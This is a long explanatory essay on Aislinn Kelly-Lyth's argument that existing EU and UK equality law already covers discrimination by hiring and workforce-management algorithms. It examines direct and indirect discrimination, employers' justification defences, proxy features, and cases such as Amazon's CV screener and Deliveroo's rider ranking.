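# Aislinn Kelly-Lyth on algorithmic discrimination at work and the reach of equality law

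## Kelly-Lyth's argument and the equality law behind it

Algorithmic management is the use of software to make or help make decisions about workers, including hiring, performance scoring, task allocation, promotion and dismissal. Such software can disadvantage women, ethnic minorities, disabled people and others even when nobody designed it to. European and UK law forbid discrimination at work on a fixed list of traits, known as protected characteristics, which includes sex, race, disability, age, religion and sexual orientation. Most of these rules are older than the software, and lawyers disagree about whether the law still works. Aislinn Kelly-Lyth, a London barrister and former Oxford researcher, argues that the prohibitions are sound but their enforcement is weak.

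Kelly-Lyth studied law at Cambridge and Harvard. The University of Oxford's profile, *Aislinn Kelly-Lyth*, lists her at its Bonavero Institute of Human Rights, on a project about rethinking employment law for algorithmic management. According to Blackstone Chambers' CV, *Aislinn Kelly-Lyth*, she held the Oxford post from 2020 to 2022, joined the Bar in 2022, and later spent four months on secondment to the Information Commissioner's Office, the UK's data protection regulator. She has acted for both employers and workers in employment cases. She wrote four of the nine works below alone and co-wrote the other five, whose arguments belong equally to her co-authors.

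- Kelly-Lyth's *Challenging Biased Hiring Algorithms* (2021) applies UK equality and data protection law to recruitment software, and proposes a scheme to encourage employers to publish equality figures.
- *The AI Act and Algorithmic Management* (2021), also hers alone, examines the EU's draft AI Act from the standpoint of workers, who would have had no access to the documentation it required.
- *Directly Discriminatory Algorithms* (2022), with the lawyer Jeremias Adams-Prassl and the computer scientist Reuben Binns, disputes the common view that biased software is mainly a matter of indirect discrimination.
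- Kelly-Lyth's *Algorithmic discrimination at work* (2023) covers the whole of EU employment equality law and is the fullest statement of her own position.
- *Algorithmic Management: Assessing the Impacts of AI at Work* (2023), with Anna Thomas, proposes that employers assess these systems and publish the results in redacted form.
- *Regulating Algorithmic Management: A Blueprint* (2023), with Adams-Prassl, Halefom Abraha and Michael Silberman, moves from discrimination to the regulation of algorithmic management in general.
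- *Legal Taxonomies of Machine Bias* (2023), with Adams-Prassl and Binns, compares kinds of machine bias with the existing categories of direct discrimination.
- Weerts, Kelly-Lyth and colleagues (2024), in *Unlawful Proxy Discrimination*, offer a framework for challenging software that relies on features closely tied to a protected characteristic.
- Kelly-Lyth's *Algorithmic discrimination* (2025), the slides of a September 2025 training lecture for lawyers, compares European with American categories and turns to the practical side of litigation.

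### How software discriminates without knowing anyone's sex or race

A typical hiring tool is a statistical model that its developers train on records of past applicants or employees and a measure of how each fared, such as a job offer, a manager's rating or a quick promotion. The model identifies the features associated with good results and scores new applicants on how far they share them. Removing sex and race from the records does not make the scores neutral.

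One reason is that the measure of success may come from prejudiced people. If managers have promoted men more readily than equally good women, a model that predicts promotion accurately will reproduce that preference. It can do so even if the data omit workers' sex, because other features act as proxies for it. These may be obvious, like the name of a girls' school, or may reveal sex only in combination. Kelly-Lyth imagines a model that rewards slow speech, active verbs and certain sports, and so favours men. Another problem is that the data may contain too few people from some groups. A face recognition system trained mostly on photographs of white men recognises black women less reliably, so if an employer uses it to check workers' identities, it will make more errors with black women.

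The best-known example is a tool that Amazon built to screen CVs and then abandoned. Jeffrey Dastin reported for Reuters in October 2018 that the company had trained it on ten years of CVs, most of them from men. The tool marked down graduates of two women's colleges and CVs containing the word "women's", as in "women's chess club captain". It also favoured verbs more common in men's CVs. Engineers neutralised the terms they had found, but they could not be sure the model would not use others. Reuters attributed the imbalance in the CVs to male dominance of the technology industry, which does not show that Amazon's recruiters had preferred men. This distinction matters in law because Kelly-Lyth and her co-authors treat software that has learned human prejudice as a case of direct discrimination.

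### The two kinds of discrimination

Three EU directives prohibit discrimination at work, and member states must carry them into national law. One covers race and ethnic origin, another covers sex, and the third covers religion or belief, disability, age and sexual orientation. Their core definitions match. An employer discriminates directly by treating one person less favourably than another in a comparable situation "on grounds of" a protected characteristic. An employer discriminates indirectly by applying "an apparently neutral provision, criterion or practice" that puts people with a protected characteristic at a particular disadvantage, unless the employer can justify it as an appropriate and necessary means to a legitimate aim.

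American law has a similar-looking pair, disparate treatment and disparate impact. The table below follows Kelly-Lyth's comparison of the two pairs in her 2025 slides.

| Concept | What happens | Intention and unconscious bias | Room for justification |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct discrimination (EU and UK) | Less favourable treatment on grounds of a protected characteristic | No intention needed; unconscious bias counts | Very narrow: a genuine occupational requirement |
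| Disparate treatment (US) | Different treatment because of a protected characteristic | Intention or an explicit classification needed; lawyers dispute whether unconscious bias counts | Very narrow: for example, a bona fide occupational qualification |
| Indirect discrimination (EU and UK) | A neutral rule puts a protected group at a particular disadvantage | Not part of the test | A proportionate means of achieving a legitimate aim |
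| Disparate impact (US) | A neutral policy has a disparate impact on a protected group | Not part of the test | "Business necessity" |

The first two rows explain much of the later argument. Software has no intent, so an American lawyer challenging a biased model that makes no explicit use of race or sex will usually turn to disparate impact. A European lawyer who follows the same reasoning will treat the case as indirect discrimination, which allows the employer to try to justify the result. But European direct discrimination has never required intent, so the software's lack of intent does not settle which category applies. Age is a partial exception to the table because the directives allow employers to justify some direct differences of treatment based on age.

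The directives also divide the burden of proof into two stages. The claimant must first establish facts from which a court may presume discrimination, known as a prima facie case. The employer must then prove that there was no unlawful discrimination. In an indirect discrimination claim about a scoring system, the claimant would show that the system puts her group, and her personally, at a disadvantage, and the employer would have to justify using it. In a direct discrimination claim, she might show that an otherwise identical man would have scored higher, and the employer would lose if it had no innocent explanation for the difference. The rule helps claimants who cannot find out how an employer reached its decision, but only if they get past the first stage. Kelly-Lyth expects claims about software to fail at that stage for lack of evidence.

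### Why UK cases appear in an argument about EU law

The Equality Act 2010, the main UK statute, contains the same two concepts and the same shift in the burden of proof. Kelly-Lyth says that the framework of UK law "largely reflects" the EU's, and she uses UK judgments to address questions the EU Court of Justice has not answered. The most important is the *JFS* case of 2009, about a Jewish school in London that gave priority to children whom the Chief Rabbi's office recognised as Jewish by descent or conversion. Lord Mance explained that direct discrimination can arise either because the ground of the decision is inherently racial, however good the motive, or because the decision-maker acts for a reason that is "subjectively racial". Kelly-Lyth sorts biased algorithms into the same two classes.

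She acknowledges that the EU court has been less explicit, though its cases take broadly the same approach. There is even less EU authority on unconscious bias. Her nearest example is *Meister*, a 2012 case in which the court held that an employer's failure to explain whom it had hired could count as evidence in a rejected candidate's favour. UK judgments do not bind the EU court, so this part of her argument is a reasonable prediction of how that court would decide a case about software.

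### The 2018 amendment and "reinforce, rather than reform"

Kelly-Lyth opens and closes the 2023 article with an exchange in the UK Parliament. In March 2018 the Labour MP Liam Byrne proposed new clauses to the Data Protection Bill (Hansard, 2018). One would have applied the employment part of the Equality Act to decisions that an algorithm makes or supports. Others would have created a right to "algorithmic fairness at work", required employers to do algorithmic impact assessments, and entitled workers to a written explanation of a decision within 14 days. Workers could have taken an employer to an employment tribunal for failing to provide one.

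The minister, Victoria Atkins, refused them all. She replied that the Equality Act already covered decisions by computer (Parallel Parliament, *Data Protection Bill (Eighth sitting) Debate*, 2018). If an algorithm rejected applicants because their names suggested a particular ethnicity, she said, the employer would be liable for race discrimination, whether or not it had intended this. She said the remaining clauses would set up "an entirely new regulatory structure" for computer-assisted decisions alone. Byrne called this picture of the labour market "Panglossian" and withdrew the proposal without a vote. He had earlier asked how many prosecutions there had been for discriminatory targeting of job advertisements. Atkins did not have the number and offered to write to him.

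Kelly-Lyth agrees with the minister about the content of the law and with Byrne about its effect. Byrne had complained that the law was not sharp enough. Kelly-Lyth answers that "the real problem is its enforceability", so policymakers should "reinforce European equality law, rather than reform it". She argues that the definitions of direct and indirect discrimination are wide enough to include decisions by software. Where their application looks uncertain, she says, the uncertainty either existed already or comes from judges who have thought of discrimination as something people do, and judges can correct that without new legislation. But they can do so only if claimants bring cases, and claimants cannot bring cases without information that employers hold. She therefore wants legislators to leave the definitions alone and compel employers to publish that information, chiefly through impact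 assessments.

Kelly-Lyth's remedy is closer to Byrne's package than the article's framing suggests. His clause on impact assessments already required employers to test their systems for discrimination. It did not require them to publish the results, which for Kelly-Lyth is the point of testing. The amendment she describes as aimed at the sharpness of the law was in good part about information.

Kelly-Lyth holds that the law is adequate on paper but weak in practice. Joe Atkinson had already made a similar argument on the UK Labour Law Blog (2020), writing that the Equality Act could largely capture "digital discrimination" but that claimants might find it hard to win. As further support, Kelly-Lyth points out that no EU member state had passed new legislation on the subject, which she thinks may reflect a consensus that existing law is wide enough. This is weak evidence, because governments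 may also fail to legislate when they have not looked into a problem or are waiting for the EU to act.

### Gaps older than algorithms

She does not claim that the law is complete. Drawing on a 2020 report for the European Commission by Janneke Gerards and Raphaële Xenidis, she accepts several gaps but denies that algorithms created them:

- Personal scope: it is unclear how far equality law protects platform workers, such as couriers who get their jobs through an app.
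- Sectoral scope and uneven protection: EU law forbids race discrimination in housing, education and services as well as at work, whereas its protection against discrimination on grounds of religion, disability, age or sexual orientation stops at employment.
- Intersectional discrimination: the law deals poorly with people who suffer from a combination of characteristics, as when a system fails black women but neither black men nor white women. In *Parris* (2016) the EU court declined to recognise a combined ground of age and sexual orientation where neither was made out alone.

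The sectoral gap matters least to her subject, because every listed characteristic is protected at work. The other two matter more, since platforms routinely manage their workers by algorithm, and a model that combines hundreds of features can easily disadvantage people with a particular combination of two characteristics. Because the gaps are old, a statute about algorithms alone would be the wrong way to close them. Their age does not justify leaving them open, though, and software may widen them.

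### The case for amending the Equality Act

Tetyana Krupiy, a lecturer at Newcastle University, centres an argument for reform on that last point in *The Need to Update the Equality Act 2010* (2024). Krupiy contends that the Act's sections on protected characteristics, direct discrimination and indirect discrimination all assume a "direct unidirectional relationship" between a person's characteristic and the treatment they complain of. Machine learning often breaks that link because a model scores each applicant by correlations in data about many other people.

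Krupiy's main example is shoe size. Men's feet mostly measure between 220 and 300 millimetres and women's between 210 and 280, so a foot length of 240 millimetres is weak evidence of a person's sex. An applicant who gets a lower score from a model because of shoe size is disadvantaged for a physical trait, much like someone rejected for their sex, but in many cases neither prohibition will help. Krupiy would therefore protect any attribute, or group of attributes, whose use reduces a person's opportunities by contributing to structural inequality. She would also accept a looser connection between the attribute and the decision. An association of 30 per cent could be enough.

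The example only partly succeeds as an objection to Kelly-Lyth. Kelly-Lyth asks whether the law protects the groups it already lists when the decision-maker is a machine. Krupiy asks whether the list should grow, and someone could answer yes to both. Another of Krupiy's examples is a stronger objection. Suppose a model penalises signs of time pressure, and so rejects a mother of four while accepting a mother of one. Krupiy thinks the rejected woman would struggle to attribute the result to her sex. That may well be right for direct discrimination, but indirect discrimination is easier to establish, since the UK Supreme Court held in *Essop* (2017) that a practice can disadvantage a group without harming every member. Krupiy's proposal would also burden employers, who would have to judge, feature by feature, what contributes to structural inequality, and she leaves the detailed legal test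 to later work.

Krupiy also uses Kelly-Lyth's joint work against the thesis. She reads the 2023 paper with Binns and Adams-Prassl as calling for an additional category of direct discrimination, to cover software that disadvantages people although its developer had no discriminatory intent and no feature or combination of features acts as a proxy. "Reinforce, rather than reform" would still hold if courts could develop this category from the existing wording, but the thesis would need an exception if Parliament had to write it. In the newest dissent, *From Estimation to Discrimination* (2026), Holli Sargeant finds current legal frameworks "ill-equipped" for some of the problems that machine learning raises, but also finds that machine learning makes some aspects of unlawful discrimination clearer than lawyers had thought.

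Equality law could also be amended to change the rules of proof instead of the definitions. The TUC, the federation of British trade unions, has drafted a bill that would treat any decision by an employer's AI system as the employer's own. On Kelly-Lyth's account, the law already does this. Another clause would change the law by requiring the employer to disprove an allegation of discrimination through reliance on an AI system, without the worker first making a prima facie case. In exchange, an employer that neither built nor modified the system would have a defence if it had audited the system for discrimination beforehand and kept safeguards in place afterwards. Kelly-Lyth holds employers liable for direct discrimination whoever wrote the software and whatever precautions they took, so on her reading some workers who would win today would lose under the TUC's bill.

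## Indirect discrimination and the employer's defence of a biased algorithm

In an indirect discrimination claim, a worker can rely on the software's effects without showing how it produced them, but the employer may justify those effects. If employers can nearly always do so by pointing to the tool's accuracy, the prohibition is weaker than Kelly-Lyth believes, and giving claimants more evidence would not solve the problem.

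### The stages of a claim

Suppose an employer rejects a woman because a hiring tool gave her a low score. To claim indirect discrimination, she must first identify a "provision, criterion or practice". Kelly-Lyth sees no difficulty here, because using the tool is a practice, just as setting applicants a written test is.

She must then show that the practice disadvantages women, herself included. EU law sets no figure for how large the disadvantage must be. If the tool accepted 40 per cent of men and 30 per cent of women, a court would have to decide whether the gap was large enough. In *Why Fairness Cannot Be Automated*, Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell explain that courts also decide case by case which groups to compare and which statistics to admit. They regard this flexibility as deliberate and useful, but warn that companies can exploit it by choosing the measure of fairness that suits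 them.

To justify using the tool, the employer first needs a legitimate aim. Saving money is unlikely to be enough on its own, and Kelly-Lyth cites two EU judgments on this point, *Hill and Stapleton* (1998) and *O'Brien* (2012). But most employers will have a better aim, such as finding people who will do the job well.

The tool must also be appropriate, meaning suitable for achieving the aim, and necessary. To show necessity, the employer must establish that no less discriminatory option was available and that the tool strikes an acceptable balance between the employer's interests and the workers'. Kelly-Lyth concludes that an employer that can reasonably obtain an equally accurate but less biased tool should use it. Her main authority is *CHEZ* (2015), an EU judgment about an electricity company's treatment of a mainly Roma district. She adds that employers should arguably also make reasonable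 efforts to reduce bias in the tool they have.

### The objection that accurate tools will pass

The law professor Philipp Hacker (2018), in *Teaching Fairness to Artificial Intelligence*, argues that the statistical basis of machine learning generally gives companies "a fast-track to justification". A court will find a tool unnecessary only if something less discriminatory would work about as well. Hacker reasons that human judgement will rarely match a tool that predicts performance accurately, so the employer can convincingly argue that it had no equally effective alternative. In his view, the employer also doesn't have to explain why any particular feature matters, because the court looks at whether the method works. Hacker is criticising equality law, which he wants to supplement with the enforcement powers of data protection law.

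In *Discriminatory algorithms. A proportionate means of achieving a legitimate aim?*, Martínez-Ramil (2022) tested the same view against EU Court of Justice judgments and a case study of an automated recruitment tool. He concluded that indirect discrimination by a machine learning system would pass the court's test in most scenarios. According to *Why the algorithmic recruiter discriminates*, the main difficulty in indirect claims likewise comes after the burden of proof has moved to the employer, when causation works as a "quasi-defence".

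### Accuracy in a biased firm

Kelly-Lyth answers with her example of the model that gives higher scores for slow speech, active verbs and certain sports. An employer trains it on past successful applications and uses it to give each new applicant a "suitability score". Female applicants tend to score lower. The employer has never investigated why the traits that raise a score go with success, but it keeps the model because high scorers later receive good reviews from their managers and quick promotions.

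The employer measures the model's accuracy against its own managers' decisions. If those managers favour men, a model that also favours men will look accurate. The employer's stated aim was to recruit competent workers, but it has shown only that the model can predict whom its managers will promote. Kelly-Lyth therefore denies that this kind of accuracy makes the tool appropriate.

Her reply draws on *Bias preservation in machine learning* (2020), in which Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell criticise measures of fairness that a perfect predictor of existing outcomes would satisfy. These measures treat the existing distribution of jobs and promotions as neutral, whereas EU equality law, on their reading, aims to reduce inequality over time. The premise about managers is also realistic. *Fairness and Bias in Algorithmic Hiring* (Fabris, Baranowska and colleagues, 2025) cites research on how racial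 and gender stereotypes may bias supervisors' ratings against women and black employees.

Much of this reply concerns what judges could decide. The table separates it from what Kelly-Lyth presents as existing law.

| Stage | Existing law | What courts could hold, on Kelly-Lyth's argument |
|---|---|---|
| Legitimate aim | Saving money is unlikely to be enough on its own | Predicting "culture fit" is not a legitimate aim if it merely preserves an unequal workforce |
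| Appropriateness | Employers may not have to explain why each feature is relevant | Employers must explain why the features suit the aim; predictive accuracy alone is not enough |
| Necessity | Employers must prefer a less discriminatory means that works equally well | Employers must also make reasonable efforts to remove bias from their tools |

The middle row matters most. There, Kelly-Lyth concedes that Hacker may have described the existing cases correctly, but she replies that the legislation does not require that approach and that European case law "could similarly evolve" to reject it. On culture fit, she relies on analogies, including an Advocate General's opinion in *Enderby*, a 1993 equal pay case. She shows that judges can close Hacker's fast track without new legislation, but not that they will. Training slides for lawyers from ERA, the Academy of European Law, still include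 the question "Correlation as justification?"

The reply is also strongest when an employer measures success by managers' opinions. An employer that tested its tool against error rates or units produced would have better evidence that the tool identifies competent workers, and the reply would do much less to weaken Hacker's objection.

Kelly-Lyth finds support for a stricter test in American law. The scholar Michael Selmi doubts that an American court would accept unexplained predictive accuracy as a defence to disparate impact. *A Labor Day Prescription for Preserving Fair Employment in the Digital Age* (Burrows, 2026) describes the American test as whether a screening device measures what the job requires. Charlotte Burrows chaired the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), the federal agency that enforces employment discrimination law, from 2021 to 2025. She recalls a 2021 case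 in which the agency won relief for women whom a trucking company had refused to hire as drivers because of a test. The company had no evidence that the test related to the job, and many of the women had already done such work successfully.

That case suggests that courts and regulators can apply a demanding test of relevance, but American policy is now moving the other way. Burrows reports that the Trump administration is attacking disparate impact law. She disputes a Justice Department opinion's claim that the law forces employers to favour some groups over others. Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance* reports that the agency has sent the White House a proposal to rescind decades-old guidelines that help employers avoid inadvertent discrimination in hiring.

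### Employers A and B

Kelly-Lyth's second example compares software with people on bias, rather than on accuracy as Hacker's objection does. Two employers know that their managers' evaluations produce different results for different groups, and both consider replacing the evaluations with a tool that scores performance. Employer A adopts the tool and uses its scores alongside sales figures when deciding on promotions. Employer B has read about algorithmic bias and keeps its managers' evaluations. The tool gives women lower scores on average, but it is less biased than the managers at either firm.

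A woman at employer A claims indirect discrimination. A admits that women score lower but argues that it wanted to evaluate workers objectively, that high scorers go on to perform well in their new roles, and that no less biased method was available. The objection about accuracy applies to the second point, but if the court accepts that point, Kelly-Lyth thinks A will probably win. She follows Hacker, who would treat a tool as proportionate if it is the least biased one available and "significantly and verifiably" reduces bias compared with other procedures. A's defence would generally fail, however, if the way the tool learned its bias made the discrimination direct.

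At employer B, a woman has gone several years without promotion despite doing well on every measure except her managers' evaluations, in which women do worse on average. B argues that these evaluations are a proportionate way to choose the best people. But B knew about the bias, rejected a tool that was practical, equally effective and less biased, and did nothing else to address it. A court might well find that B's practice was not necessary, so B could lose while the employer that adopted the biased algorithm wins.

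Kelly-Lyth denies that this means the law forces employers to automate. B had other options, such as training its managers about implicit bias or giving their evaluations less weight, and she thinks it "unrealistic" to imagine a court requiring a particular tool. She would advise A to consider training as well. Even if A's practice is justified today, it may later cease to be.

Kelly-Lyth denies that the law would require B to automate, and she is right that a court would not order it. A judgment against B would mean that B had failed to justify its own practice, and B could choose what to do next. But the law could still put pressure on B to adopt the tool. Kelly-Lyth offers no evidence that training or reweighting would reduce the gap as much as the tool would. If they did not, B would still be using the more discriminatory of two equally effective methods, and it could lose again on the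 ordinary test of necessity. B would then have to adopt the tool or find some other way to assess its staff, which would come close to a legal requirement to automate.

Her argument about accuracy reduces this pressure on B to automate, because B has to consider the tool only if it identifies good employees about as well as the managers do. If the only evidence is that managers later praise the people the tool selected, B can say that nobody has shown that it works, which is the same doubt that threatens A's defence.

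### Whether hiring tools are less biased than people

Both cases depend on Kelly-Lyth's stipulation that the tool is less biased than the managers. Recent research does not support this as a general assumption. Fabris, Hacker and colleagues surveyed work on hiring algorithms in computer science, law and philosophy. They concluded that whether such systems can be less biased than low-tech alternatives, and which types can, "currently remains unanswered".

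They describe extensive evidence of human bias. In experiments, employers contacted black applicants less often than white applicants whose applications were otherwise identical, and other field experiments have found discrimination against women and non-white applicants. But the survey also includes software that treated women worse, such as a professional network's system for suggesting contacts, which recommended women less often than men with similar success rates. These findings do not show whether people or software would be more biased in the same firm, for the same job.

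Hughes, Konnikov and colleagues (2025), in *Problematizing the role of artificial intelligence in hiring and organizational inequalities*, reviewed 212 publications and were more critical. They warn that AI can hide inequality in hiring while making the results look legitimate. They also object to presenting AI as a cure for human bias, because this directs attention to individual recruiters and away from inequality across the organisation. The review maps debates and assumptions without formally grading the quality of the studies, so it cannot establish how often tools outperform people.

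An employer in A's position therefore cannot rely on the general claim that software is fairer. It would need to compare its own tool with its own managers, ideally before replacing them. B could point to the unsettled research to explain its caution, but this would not help much if B had never tried to reduce the bias it knew about.

### Disability and reasonable accommodation

Comparing average scores is a poor way to find discrimination against disabled people, because disabilities differ so much that an assessment may work well for most disabled applicants and still exclude one of them. Some tools do work less well for disabled people as a group. Kelly-Lyth cites studies in which software misread disabled people's facial expressions more often, recognised their speech less well, or labelled text that mentioned disability as "toxic".

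A second difficulty comes from the legal meaning of disability. In *Chacón Navas* (2006) the EU court defined it as a limitation resulting from a person's impairment. The EU joined the United Nations Convention on the Rights of Persons with Disabilities in 2010, and since *HK Danmark* (2013) the court has instead asked whether an impairment "in interaction with various barriers" may hinder someone's full participation in working life. Whether a tool disables someone can therefore depend on how and where an employer uses it. For instance, a model might correctly predict that an applicant will struggle in a typical noisy office but be wrong about how she would perform in a quieter one, and testing the software alone would not reveal this.

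EU law deals with individual cases through the duty of reasonable accommodation, which requires an employer to adapt its arrangements for a disabled person unless the burden is disproportionate. For a hiring test, this could mean extra time, a version that works with a screen reader, or a different assessment. Developers have to build in accessibility when they design the software, but on the accepted view of EU law the duty begins only when the employer knows of a particular person's disability. The UN's Special Rapporteur on disability rights has suggested that the duty may have an "anticipatory dimension", which would require employers to act before a disabled person applies. Kelly-Lyth reports this suggestion but does not treat it as the law.

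Kelly-Lyth uses indirect discrimination to fill part of the gap. An employer that chooses a tool without accessibility functions may be liable if the tool disadvantages disabled people and an equally effective alternative was reasonably available. Liability does not depend on whether the employer knew of anyone's disability, so employers have a reason to consider accessibility before they buy a tool.

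An indirect discrimination claim works best for people who share a recognisable barrier, such as blind applicants who cannot use a test without a screen reader. Someone with a rare condition, or an unusual combination of conditions, may be unable to show group disadvantage, for the same reasons that make group statistics unreliable. That person must rely on accommodation, which requires disclosing the disability. Kelly-Lyth accepts that the need for disclosure is a weakness of the duty to accommodate, and that an alternative assessment may be worse than the one it replaces. She replies that neither problem began with algorithms. That is true, but these applicants still have limited protection.

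Much of the practical detail in her account, including her examples of quiet workplaces, extra time and screen readers, comes from guidance that the EEOC issued in May 2022 on software and the Americans with Disabilities Act. The Justice Department announced it at the time as a technical assistance document based on the Act, regulations and existing policy. The EEOC has since taken it down. Cullen (2025), in *AI Guidance About-Face Shouldn't Alter Employers' Approach*, reported that the agency removed a set of AI documents on 27 January 2025, after President Trump ordered a review of his predecessor's AI policies. *Gone but Not Forgotten* (2025), a briefing by the law firm Cooley, lists the disability guidance among those documents.

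The document was still missing in March 2026, according to *The Federal Government Quietly Removed Its AI Hiring Guidance* (National Law Review, 2026). A landing page on AI and disability remained, but its link to the guidance was broken. The guidance had never been binding, and its removal did not change the Act. The removal also does little to weaken Kelly-Lyth's argument, because she used the document to illustrate how tools can exclude disabled people and took the legal duty from EU law. Her footnote links to an archived copy.

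### Deliveroo's ranking of riders

Kelly-Lyth's worked examples concern hiring and promotion, but an Italian case shows how indirect discrimination can also apply to the allocation of work. On 31 December 2020, in a case three trade unions had brought a year earlier, a court in Bologna ruled against the system that the food delivery company Deliveroo had used to rank its riders. Piccininni (2022), in *Counterfactual fairness*, reconstructs the system from the court documents.

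Riders booked their working hours through an app every Monday. Those with the highest ranking could book from 11:00, the middle group from 15:00 and the lowest from 17:00, when few good slots remained. One rider told the court that people in the top group could book up to 40 hours, while those in the bottom group might get one or two. The ranking depended on a reliability index and a participation index. Riders lost reliability points if they booked a session and did not log in from the right area within 15 minutes of its start. The participation index depended on how many sessions they had booked at busy times, such as weekend evenings.

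Riders who were absent because they were on strike, ill, disabled or caring for a child lost points, like those who simply did not turn up. The company argued that the ranking did not consider the reasons for absence and that anyone who logged in kept their points, even without making a delivery. The judge rejected this because a striking or sick rider could not be expected to appear in the delivery area on time. The court found indirect discrimination because an apparently neutral rule disadvantaged riders who had legitimate reasons to be absent.

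Striking is not on the EU directives' list of protected characteristics, though Italian courts treat trade union conviction as a protected belief. The reasoning about disability is closer to Kelly-Lyth's subject. The ruling was open to appeal, and the company had already stopped using the system. The case is still a useful counterexample to the view that employers will routinely justify such systems, because the company had shown that it could distinguish between absences by using a simulation to avoid deducting points when a rider had an accident at work or the app failed. The court treated its failure to do the same for other legitimate absences as a deliberate choice.

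## Direct discrimination by proxy and by learned bias

An employer that can show its tool is accurate, or less biased than its managers, has a defence to indirect discrimination. The same evidence will rarely help if the tool discriminates directly. In *Test-Achats* (2011), the EU Court of Justice ruled against insurers using gender to set premiums, even though gender helps them predict claims.

Kelly-Lyth came to stress direct discrimination only after 2021. Her 2023 article observes that many European scholars had treated it as the less important category for algorithms, and a footnote lists her own *Challenging Biased Hiring Algorithms* among their works. *Directly Discriminatory Algorithms*, which she wrote with Adams-Prassl and Binns, disagreed, calling a narrow focus on indirect discrimination "normatively undesirable and legally flawed". The three still gave indirect discrimination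 an important role, so the change is in emphasis, but it would deprive many employers of a defence that might well have succeeded.

A tool can discriminate directly in either of the two ways set out in *JFS*. The discrimination is inherent if the tool applies a criterion inextricably linked to a protected characteristic, and subjective if the characteristic influences the decision-maker, even unconsciously.

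### Criteria inextricably linked to a characteristic

The standard EU example of inherent discrimination is *Dekker* (1990), in which an employer refused to hire a pregnant woman. The court held that this was direct sex discrimination, because only women can be refused a job because of pregnancy. Kelly-Lyth argues that a tool discriminates in the same way if it gives a lower score for the name of a girls' school than for the name of a boys' school.

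UK judges use a stricter formula. In *James v Eastleigh* (1990), a council let people swim free once they reached the state pension age, which was then 60 for women and 65 for men, so between those ages women swam free and men paid. This was direct discrimination even though the rule left older men unharmed, because everyone disadvantaged by the difference in pension ages was a man. Later UK judgments call this "exact correspondence", meaning that a criterion may leave some members of the protected group unharmed but must not disadvantage anyone outside it.

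The EU court has been more flexible. In *WABE* (2021), it held that an employer's ban on all visible political, philosophical or religious signs was not direct discrimination, since anyone may have a religion or belief. But it held that a ban on only large, conspicuous signs could be, because some religions require their followers to wear something large, such as a headscarf. Weerts and colleagues point out that some people wear large signs for political reasons, so the second ban would not be direct discrimination under a test of exact correspondence.

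Parviainen (2024), in *Challenges of Direct Discrimination in Algorithmic Recruitment*, reviewed the EU judgments and found three kinds of inextricable link. A criterion may affect only members of the protected group, as in *Dekker*, affect every member of the group, or completely exclude the group or a defined part of it. Parviainen considers complete exclusion the most useful for hiring software, because a model's proxies usually affect some people outside the group and miss some members of it. The table gives the main cases from her review. She finds the cases somewhat inconsistent.

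| Case | Criterion | Inextricable link? |
|---|---|---|
| *Dekker* (1990) | Pregnancy | Yes, to sex |
| *Maruko* (2008) | Marriage, where same-sex couples could not marry | Possibly, to sexual orientation; the national court had to decide |
| *Hay* (2013) | Marriage, although some opposite-sex couples in civil partnerships also lost | Yes, to sexual orientation |
| *Jyske Finans* (2017) | Country of birth | No, not to ethnic origin |
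| *Bedi* (2018) | Entitlement to an early pension, which non-disabled people could also have | No, not to disability |
| *WABE* (2021), second case | Large, conspicuous signs of belief | Possibly, to particular religions |

### Proxy capacity and proxy use

Hiring models seldom rely on anything as obvious as pregnancy, so Weerts and colleagues divide the search for inherent discrimination into two parts. *Proxy capacity* is how well a feature, or a combination of features, can reveal a protected characteristic. *Proxy use* is how much the model relied on that information to someone's disadvantage. A claimant needs to show both. For example, a photograph of a face can reveal skin colour, but a model that processes photographs does not necessarily use that information against anyone.

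In their example, two ordinary features together identify a person as a man, though neither does so alone. A school took only boys until a certain year and then admitted girls. Once the school has many female graduates, attendance alone reveals little about a person's sex, and age alone reveals little too. But everyone above a certain age who attended the school is a man. If a model rewards that combination, no woman can benefit.

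A developer could check whether school and years since graduation can together serve as a proxy for sex by training a second model to predict sex from them. If it predicts well, the two features have proxy capacity. The second model should be of the same type as the hiring model, so that it can find the same kinds of pattern. To test whether the hiring model uses the proxy, the developer would change the features and see whether the score changed. The proxy must have had a significant influence on the result, though it need not have been the main cause.

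The school example fits the EU cases better than the UK ones. The model disadvantages women, but also all the men who went to other schools, so a strict UK judge might find no exact correspondence with sex. A model that penalised the older graduates of a former girls' school would be an easier case, since everyone it penalised would be a woman.

Weerts and colleagues use US census data to show that a standard statistical check can miss a proxy. Their dataset has 48,842 records from 1994. They measured the mutual information between sex and each of several other features, which is the amount by which knowing the feature reduces uncertainty about a person's sex. The highest score was only 0.271, for the person's relationship to the householder, on a scale that they describe as running from 0 for independent variables to 1 for interchangeable ones. The counts look very different:

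| Relationship | Women | Men |
|---|---|---|
| Husband | 1 | 19,715 |
| Wife | 2,328 | 3 |
| Unmarried | 3,928 | 1,197 |
| Own child | 3,376 | 4,205 |
| Other relative | 689 | 817 |
| Not in family | 5,870 | 6,713 |

"Husband" and "Wife" reveal sex almost perfectly, but the score is an average over all the records, including large categories that mix men and women. The score is also closer to its maximum than it seems. It can be reproduced from the counts only with natural logarithms, which put the uncertainty about sex at about 0.635 before one knows the relationship and 0.364 afterwards, so a perfect proxy would have scored 0.635, not 1. The practical lesson is still to examine the categories one by one.

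Searching more widely brings a different risk, because a developer who tests every combination of features against every subgroup will find some strong links that exist only by chance. Testing whether a model uses a proxy also becomes harder as proxies become more complex. A tester could easily have deleted the word "women's" from a CV and scored it again with Amazon's tool, but rewriting a CV in the style of the other sex without changing anything else is much harder.

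### How close the link must be

Gerards and Xenidis (2020), in *Algorithmic discrimination in Europe*, noted that the EU court had never said whether a proxy must overlap nearly 100 per cent with a protected characteristic or whether 80 or 90 per cent would be enough. Kelly-Lyth replied in 2023 that courts had already struggled with this question in cases without algorithms. That is true, but the question matters more now because a model can find proxies with every degree of overlap.

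Weerts and colleagues give a better answer in the 2024 paper, where they argue that a percentage is the wrong measure because the link in the decided cases was deterministic. But for the protected characteristic, the criterion would not have applied to the claimant in the same way. The man in *James* would have reached pension age but for his sex. A pregnant woman would not be pregnant but for her sex, even though most women are not pregnant at any given time. A proxy with only a statistical link to the characteristic generally counts as indirect discrimination.

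The census data include a perfect overlap that would probably fail this test. All 23 people whose native country was Laos were in the category "Asian-Pac-Islander". Weerts and colleagues doubt that a court would find an inextricable link, partly because the group is small and partly because it is not clear that these people would have had a different native country but for their race. *Jyske Finans* also rules out presuming that each country has only one ethnic origin.

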